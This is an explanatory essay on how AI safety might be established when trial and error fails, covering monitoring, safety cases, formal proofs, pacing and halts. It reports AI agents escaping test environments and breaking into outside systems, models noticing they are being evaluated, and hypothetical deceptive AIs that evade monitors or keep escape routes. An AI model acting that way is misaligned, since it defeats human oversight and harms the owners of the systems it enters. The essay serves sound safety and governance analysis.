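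OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, sets out separate protections for research, use by staff and public release. They include a central system that can cut off a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. OpenAI has also begun to write safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A fast halt would have been valuable in September, but in AISI's incident it would have saved very little time unless somebody had been watching the agents as they worked, because stopping them took an hour and noticing them took up to three days. AISI is introducing such monitoring and now requires testers to justify giving a model internet access.

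These measures are sensible, and AISI (2026) states the principle behind them, that test environments must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected. But sealing a test also makes it less like real use. An artificial internet gives a model more clues that it is in a simulation, and Astra was already finding plenty. A developer that removes the internet connection to make training safer will have less evidence of what the model does once it is connected, unless the imitation is very good.

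### A finding with an expiry date

In August 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of the risks from its models, covering February to July. It judged the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment to be low. In its previous assessment, it had rated that risk "very low", as a security blogger's summary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed this judgement in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) tended to agree that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They did not think Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training had established that the risk was low, and they called the company's evidence "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were also not confident that its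 methods would have detected a higher risk. Non-public examples led them to think its monitoring was weaker than it looked from outside.

The review was also limited because Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the internal version of Anthropic's assessment, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

A finding of this kind goes out of date when capabilities grow, even if nothing else changes. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of being willing to cause a catastrophe and a 1% chance of being able to. If these are independent, the risk is 0.2%. If the next model is equally likely to be willing but has a 50% chance of being able, the risk is 10%. If the 0.2% had instead come from good evidence that the model was only 1% likely to be willing, a 50% chance of being able would have raised the risk to only 0.5%.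 Testers who know only the total risk can't tell which situation they are in, so METR's reason for its verdict matters more than the verdict itself.

Capabilities can also change quickly. AISI reported in May that, in its narrow set of hacking tests, the length of the tasks models can complete on their own had been doubling every few months, and that the doubling had sped up. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among the limitations of its assessment that abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models get larger, and that evaluation awareness might be more common than the company believes.

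Testers may not notice when the finding stops being true. In November METR reviewed another part of the assessment, on the danger that AI might take over AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but adds that those models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Anthropic's best tests in that area could no longer show that something was beyond a model's ability, because models now score near the top of them. Cotra thinks it is hard to put a confident limit on the risk even for the next few months.

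### Forecasting failures nobody has seen

A developer might test a model on a few thousand requests and then release it to people who will send billions. By counting failures in the test, the developer learns little about failures too rare to appear in it. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, found a way to forecast such failures from the same test.

They did not just record whether each request produced the bad behaviour. They estimated the probability that it would. A request that produces a harmless answer on nearly every attempt may still have a one-in-a-million chance of producing a dangerous one, and testers can estimate such small chances by calculating how likely the model is to write a particular text. Jones and colleagues then looked at the worst requests in the sample. If p is the highest probability among n requests, they found that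 −log p tends to shrink in proportion to a power of n. With invented numbers, the pattern might look like this:

| Number of requests | Chance that the worst one produces the behaviour |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 100 million |
| 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 million | 1 in 100 |

Here, each hundredfold increase in requests halves the number of zeros. Testers who tried 10,000 requests would probably see no failures, but they could calculate the first two rows, use them to forecast the third, and then repair the model before release.

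Jones and colleagues checked such forecasts against larger samples, for behaviours that included helping with dangerous chemistry and choosing actions that seek power. The method worked for up to about a thousand times as many requests as they had tested. For misuse, 86% of the forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true risk. This is accurate enough to warn a developer that a failure is coming, but much less useful for showing that a catastrophic failure is rarer than some very small tolerable rate, because an error of ten or a hundred times could change the conclusion.

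The forecasts also assume that later requests will come from the same mixture as the test requests, and that the trend among the worst requests will continue. The first assumption fails when people deliberately search for weaknesses, and the second fails if a model follows one of Arvan's rules and does harm only when it has a real chance of success. If no test convincingly offers that chance, the probability of harm may be close to zero for every test request, and the later jump will not show in the trend. The method is therefore most reliable for failures that occur occasionally and by chance, which are also the ones developers have the best hope of learning from after release.

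## What can establish safety when trial and error cannot?

Engineers and regulators have other options for failures that are too rare to appear in a test or too harmful to allow in one. They can limit the harm an error does, so that trial and error becomes tolerable again. They can also argue that the system is safe from how it works, prove mathematically that it is safe, or decide not to build it. Each option has requirements that may not be met in the cases where people most want to use it.

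### Learning behind a barrier

Morone and Woodhouse asked why dangerous civilian technologies had not yet caused a catastrophe in the United States. They thought luck was part of the reason, and that some of the harm might still come. But they also found that the people dealing with toxic chemicals, reactors, gene splicing and threats to the atmosphere had all used parts of the same method, often without realising it.

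In this method, regulators guard against the worst outcome before they know how likely it is, and assume the danger is greater than it probably is. They then run tests and study small mishaps, starting with the most serious dangers, and tighten or relax the protection as they learn. According to Morone and Woodhouse, ordinary trial and error works well only when errors are mild enough to bear and people find out about them fairly soon, and the protection is meant to create those conditions.

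Regulators can add protection at any point between a mistake and a disaster. They can limit the number or size of nuclear reactors, require emergency cooling so that a leak doesn't melt the core, require a strong building around the reactor, or hand out iodine pills to protect the thyroid gland. They can also ban reactors completely, which is the safest option but the most expensive.

Gene splicing came closest to the full method because its dangers were unusually easy to contain and to test. The dangers of reactors were harder to test because a deliberate meltdown would have shown only one of the many courses an accident could take, so engineers used experiments to answer narrower questions. In the early 1950s, for example, they feared that boiling water would make a reactor unstable. They let the water boil in small experimental reactors, found that the reactors stayed stable, and then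 designed power plants that use boiling water.

The method didn't suit the greenhouse effect, because nobody can put a barrier around the atmosphere or run a small trial of it, and the harm arrives late. A 1985 study suggested that most of the warming from gases already released had not yet happened, so waiting for clear evidence was risky.

Too much caution can also make a rule useless. The Delaney Clause, an American law, bans any amount of a food additive that causes cancer in animals. As instruments improved, chemists could find traces of suspect substances in nearly all food, and officials rarely applied the rule.

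AI developers can follow the same method by keeping a new model in a sealed environment and giving it more access as they learn about it. But unlike the bacteria discussed at Asilomar, AI models can search their environment for weaknesses, and OpenAI's models have found several ways out of theirs. Good behaviour at one level of access is also only weak evidence of good behaviour at the next, so developers need some other reason to think that the next step is small.

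### Releasing a little at a time

OpenAI practices a cautious form of trial and error that it calls iterative deployment. It releases a model, watches how people use and misuse it, fixes what goes wrong, and later releases a more capable one. The company has argued that it can't foresee everything millions of people will do with a model by studying it in a laboratory, and that society adapts more easily to a series of small changes than to one large one.

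OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* applies the same thinking to regulation. It recommends "establishing consensus safeguards today, learning from experience, and strengthening rules as capabilities evolve". Its proposals draw on the company's investigation of the July incident, in which OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Trial and error works well for failures like this one, which people could survive and trace.

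It suits others badly. MIRI's *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research*, a December 2025 essay by a former ExxonMobil engineer, distinguishes evident failures from hidden ones. A driver soon notices a flat tyre, but may not discover that the spare is flat until they need it. In a refinery, the dangerous hidden failure is often an emergency valve that has stuck open, which goes unnoticed because nobody uses the valve in normal operation.

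An AI system that would seize power only if it had a real chance of succeeding has a hidden failure of this kind. A long record of good service tells us little about that failure, just as a driver can make a thousand trips without learning whether the spare tyre is flat. The engineer worries most that training may turn evident failures into hidden ones by teaching a deceptive model to deceive more skilfully.

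### Waiting between models

Even obvious failures take time to find. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, outlines a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators inside the companies, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and measures to pace the whole field. The speed limit is meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build ever better successors.

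The law would impose a wait of 60 to 90 days, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, but Anthropic has adopted a wait of only 14 days. After training a model that advances the frontier, the company will wait that long before using it for research aimed at making future models more capable. It also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) adds that the 14-day wait could become longer.

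The length of past investigations gives a rough idea of what such a wait could achieve. AISI noticed its agents' attacks within about three days, so 14 days would have been enough. METR published its review of Anthropic's August risk assessment in October, which would just about fit into 60 to 90 days. But one of the incidents in which a Claude model broke into a real system went unnoticed for more than half a year, which is longer than either wait.

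The mathematician Olle Häggström compared Amodei's earlier proposals to slowing from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour while driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. In Häggström (2026), *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, he lowers his opinion of the plan and says that slowing to 85 would have been a better comparison. He thinks the driver should stop. He imagines six more generations of Claude once self-improvement takes off. Six 14-day waits would add 84 days, while six of the proposed legal waits would add a year to a year and a half.

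Delaying a technology is useful only if people learn something in the meantime. *Regulation of Emerging Risks* (2016), a law article, suggests that regulators should impose a moratorium on a risky new technology and use the time to organise experiments on its dangers. The moratorium would also keep the industry from becoming too powerful to regulate before the evidence arrived. The article's examples are fracking, e-cigarettes and self-driving cars, and experiments on these can continue after many failures. Experiments on an AI that might take over would have to be contained, and a longer moratorium would not make contained tests more realistic.

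### A small safety case

Suppose that a company wants an AI agent to repair its accounting software on a sealed network, and must first write a safety case, a structured argument that the agent is safe enough for this job. The main claim is that, over the next three months, the agent has less than a one in 1,000 chance of seriously harming anyone outside the company. A first draft of the case might look like this:

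| Sub-claim | Evidence | Attempted rebuttal |
|---|---|---|
| The agent cannot reach outside computers | testers searched for a month and closed every route they found | an AI did much of the searching and may have kept a route to itself |
| Staff will stop it if it tries | the monitoring system caught 97 of 100 staged attempts | people staged them, and the agent may hide its own attempts better |
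| Its code will be harmless in use | a programmer reads every change | the programmer may miss a well-hidden weakness |

The figures in the second row are uncertain. With three misses in 100, the monitoring could be missing as many as about 8% of attempts, at 95% confidence. At that rate, if the agent were certain to try to escape, the barrier would have to stop about 99 attempts in 100 to bring the risk from escape alone below one in 1,000. This calculation also assumes that the barrier and the monitoring fail independently, but an agent clever enough to defeat one may well be able to defeat the other.

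The argument also has a gap, because all three sub-claims could be true and the agent could still persuade an employee to carry a file out of the building. The company has to add a sub-claim about persuasion or narrow its main claim.

Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, computer scientists who have worked on aircraft and other critical systems for decades, want writers of safety cases to look for such gaps. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2024), they say that sub-claims should together guarantee the claim they support. They call a recorded doubt a defeater. The writers must refute each defeater or openly accept it as a residual risk, and they keep the refuted ones on file so that a reviewer can see which doubts have already been considered.

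They also ask how much each piece of evidence adds, and whether it would support the opposite claim nearly as well. Suppose the company is 90% sure its agent is safe, and that a safe agent would pass a certain test 99% of the time, while a dangerous one would pass 90% of the time. A pass should raise the company's confidence only to 90.8%. A case could contain fifty reports of such tests and still prove very little, particularly if the tests all had the same weakness.

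Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish a measurement from the useful claim someone draws from it. The company measured how often its monitoring caught staged attempts, but it needs to know how often the monitoring would catch real ones. A theory has to connect the two. In the Comet's case, knowledge of metal fatigue linked the cracks in the tank to the cabins in service. AI developers have no comparable theory, so Bloomfield and Rushby think random tests and "red-teaming", in which people try to make a model misbehave, "deliver very low confidence".

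The best evidence shows that a danger is impossible, not just unlikely. A power reactor can't explode like an atomic bomb because its core doesn't contain enough of the right material, and Bloomfield and Rushby consider this much stronger than any calculation that an explosion is improbable. For components that nobody fully understands, they recommend a guard, a simpler device that checks each action before allowing it. Engineers can then concentrate on the guard, provided that recognising a bad action is easier than inventing a good one. This holds for a payment above a set limit, but much less for a clever piece of code or a business plan.

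### What aircraft makers do first

The safety case comes last in the process that Bloomfield and Rushby describe for critical systems such as autopilots. In simplified form, engineers:

1. describe the environment in which the system will work
2. state what it has to do there
3. look for circumstances that could lead to harm
4. set safety requirements, including tolerable failure rates
5. check that those requirements deal with all the hazards
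6. specify how the system will work
7. verify that the finished system meets its requirements
8. assemble the case that all of this is enough.

General-purpose AI makes nearly every step difficult. Its developers don't know where people will use it, which undermines the first five steps, and nobody understands in detail how a trained model works, which undermines the next two. Bloomfield and Rushby found hardly any mention of guards or similar defences in the safety plans of governments and companies. Most plans relied on adjusting the model itself after a bad test, which Bloomfield and Rushby saw as trusting the source of the danger to prevent it.

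Safety cases are vulnerable to complacency and confirmation bias. Developers usually write them to get permission to go ahead, so they tend to look for supporting evidence. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft with a recent safety case caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, concluded that the people preparing the safety case had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years, and had treated the work as a paperwork exercise. Their trust in that record of trial and error had made them less careful about the safety case, which was meant to supplement it.

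OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, calls for structured safety documents before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. It describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" that will be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity. By November, OpenAI had introduced safety cases and required a review before a model moved from research to internal use, and another before release.

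The guidelines include some protection against one-sided evidence. According to Bu Shuqing's Chinese news report, *OpenAI Issues Safety Guidelines for AI Training*, someone outside the group that wrote the case must write a dissenting report, look for flaws in the case and estimate the risk separately. The training team must reply. The chief scientist and the senior leaders for research and safety then review the case, and any of them can veto the run. Training also pauses automatically if nobody answers an urgent alert in time.

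These rules are much better than letting a team approve its own work, but the writers, dissenters and vetoing executives all have the same employer. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes a partial remedy that began in November. Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce are examining OpenAI's models and safeguards from inside the company, under rules about conflicts of interest and publication. Outsiders can make it harder to leave out unfavourable evidence, but they can't supply the missing theory that would make test results strong evidence about a new model.

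### Proving it

A mathematical proof can cover every case, including those that nobody has tried. In 2024 David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed "guaranteed safe" AI, which has three parts. A world model describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then checks a proof that, if the world model is accurate, the system will meet the specification, or gives a guaranteed limit on the chance that it won't.

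For example, suppose a water tank's specification requires that the water never rise above 10 metres. In the world model, the pump raises the level by at most one metre a minute, and the valve takes a minute to close. If the controller always starts closing the valve when the water reaches 8 metres, the level can't go above 9, however long the tank operates. We can work this out without running any trials.

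Now somebody installs a pump that raises the level by three metres a minute. The water reaches 11 metres and the tank overflows. The proof contains no mistake, but it applies only to the pump in the world model. It also doesn't show whether the water is poisonous, because the specification covers only the water's depth.

Bloomfield and Rushby call the proposal an exception among AI safety plans that otherwise rely on weak evidence, and they agree that a proof is stronger in principle than counting successes. But they say the proposal covers only three of their eight steps: describing the environment, setting safety requirements and verifying the result. It leaves out searching for hazards and checking that the requirements cover them, which they consider among the most difficult steps and the most likely to fail.

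According to Bloomfield and Rushby, no modern airliner has crashed because its software failed to meet its requirements, though the industry uses very little formal proof. The software-related accidents came from requirements that were wrong or incomplete. In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people, software pushed the plane's nose down after a single faulty sensor wrongly showed that the nose was too high. The designers had not dealt properly with that hazard, so proving that the software met its requirements would not have prevented the crashes.

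Proofs have become far easier to get since Dalrymple and colleagues published their paper. In 2026, AI systems solved famous mathematical problems and supplied proofs that computers could check line by line. People don't have to trust the AI that wrote such a proof, because a small, well-understood program can check it. Developers could use these proofs for the simpler parts of a system, where it is fairly clear what must never happen, such as a guard or the software that isolates a model from the internet.

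Making proofs easier to produce strengthens verification, which aircraft makers were already doing well. It helps less with the world model and the specification, which leaves the harder question of what to prove. One of the results OpenAI published in September shows that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds. The theorem is correct about the equations, but real water can't move infinitely fast, because it consists of molecules and the equations treat it as perfectly smooth. A proof about an AI agent would likewise be about a model of the world, and that model would have to include the people the agent might deceive.

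### When nobody can write the specification

Joshua Achiam, who later became OpenAI's head of mission alignment, complained on Twitter in 2021 that people worried about extinction from AI had rejected the safety methods of other engineering fields. He called this one of the "dumbest mistakes" that smart people had ever made. In 2022 he urged them to write a specification, which he imagined as hundreds of pages setting out the right behaviour and the acceptable errors for each use.

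In his reply, *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* (2026), Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, describes the engineering firm where he worked from 2015 to 2021. His colleagues built missile guidance systems and a sensor for the Parker Solar Probe, which flies through the Sun's outer atmosphere. Engineers there knew exactly what each part had to do and under what conditions. They understood each part well enough to predict its behaviour in numbers, and used heat, vibration and radiation tests mainly to check those predictions. An unexpected reading meant they had missed something, even if the part passed.

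The engineers couldn't test the sensor inside the Sun's atmosphere beforehand, but it worked the first time. So a first try that nobody can repeat can succeed if the engineers understand the device and its surroundings well enough.

Byrnes doubts that anyone could write Achiam's specification for an AI with human-level general intelligence. He imagines an AI that founds and runs a company as Jeff Bezos did. When Bezos started Amazon in 1994, nobody could have written instructions for running a cloud computing business, because the idea didn't exist. The AI would be valuable because it would likewise do things its makers had not thought of.

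Byrnes argues that specifying only what an AI must not do, such as break the law, is not enough to establish safety. A capable AI that follows the letter of a long list of prohibitions will find loopholes. If it follows the spirit of the list, the single rule "Don't do bad things" would work as well as 300 pages. In either case, developers don't know how to make sure it obeys.

Byrnes's readers made some good points in Achiam's favour. One noted that AI companies already write long specifications for their chatbots, with some success. Another suggested working backwards from the unwanted outcome, as accident researchers do. An engineer can protect a device from lightning by making sure it is never outdoors in a thunderstorm, without specifying everything else it does. A third thought that developers could start by making models extremely reliable at narrow tasks. Byrnes compared this to perfecting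 a car on a warm indoor track when people will drive it fast in cold rain.

He doesn't expect gradual progress to close that gap. He writes that people who feared a bomb might ignite the atmosphere would not be safe if they first tried one a tenth as powerful, then one twice that size, and so on. This is right if each test shows only that the atmosphere didn't ignite. But physicists could also use the smaller tests to measure how hot the air became and compare the results with their calculations. Fermi approached a chain reaction safely because he used counters to measure how close he was. AI developers can't yet measure how close a model is to turning against them.

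Byrnes and Achiam disagree less than their tone suggests. Byrnes thinks that the methods of high-reliability engineering are the minimum for getting something right the first time, and that people must find a way to apply them to an AI's motives instead of its individual actions, though he admits he doesn't know how. Achiam's advice is already practical for an agent with a narrow job, such as the one repairing accounting software, because its makers can state what it must never do and build barriers to enforce that. But most of the money is in agents with wider freedom, and his advice becomes less practical as companies grant them more of it.

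### Leaving it unbuilt

According to MIRI's engineer, mature industries don't start an operation if they can't guarantee its safety with enough confidence. The history of nuclear power suggests that they don't always meet this standard, and the engineer concedes in a footnote that companies will try almost anything, often including motivated reasoning, before they shut a plant. The standard is still useful for comparison. A well-run refinery routinely accepts roughly a one in 10,000 chance per year that any single source of risk will kill one person. NASA's limit for losing a crew is one in 270 per mission, and the astronauts know and accept the risk.

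For AI, the engineer starts with the median answer in a 2023 survey of AI researchers, a 5% to 10% chance of human extinction. An international ban on superintelligence might reduce this by a factor of ten or a hundred, and a huge investment in alignment research by another factor of ten. These are very rough guesses, and they cover the whole future of the field, so they aren't directly comparable with a refinery's yearly risk. Even the most hopeful combination would leave a risk of 5 in 100,000, about 17 times the limit that Compton reportedly set for igniting the atmosphere.

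Amodei considers a halt "both infeasible and undesirable", though he writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he argues that not building AI would either deprive people of its benefits, including cures for most major diseases, or leave AI to authoritarian governments. He also thinks a careful company at the front can push its rivals to be more careful.

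Whether that justifies taking part depends on how the rivals respond. Suppose a careful developer has a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe if it builds a superintelligence first, a careless one has a 10% chance, and each is equally likely to win. The total risk is 6%. If the careful developer drops out, the total rises to 10%, so taking part reduces the risk as long as neither developer changes its behavior. But competition may make both of them hurry. If that raises their risks to 4% and 16%, the total with both in the race is 10%, the same as if the careful developer had stayed out.

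The writer Zvi Mowshowitz suspects that something like this is happening. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), he agrees that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but he objects to assuming that good management and moderate caution will be enough for superintelligence. He also thinks that Anthropic draws other companies into a race towards superintelligence while setting them a standard that is still far too low.

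Both sides' numbers would change if every developer stopped, because the risk from superintelligence would be close to zero for as long as the agreement lasted. Governments would have to detect and prevent secret projects, and people would die of diseases that AI might have cured, which is the harm Wildavsky warned about. A halt also doesn't make the technology safer by itself. MIRI's engineer would keep it in place until people understood artificial minds well enough to predict how one will behave and to change its motives directly. Byrnes wants the same kind of understanding, and without it Bloomfield and Rushby's safety cases have no theory to connect a good test result with good behaviour in use.
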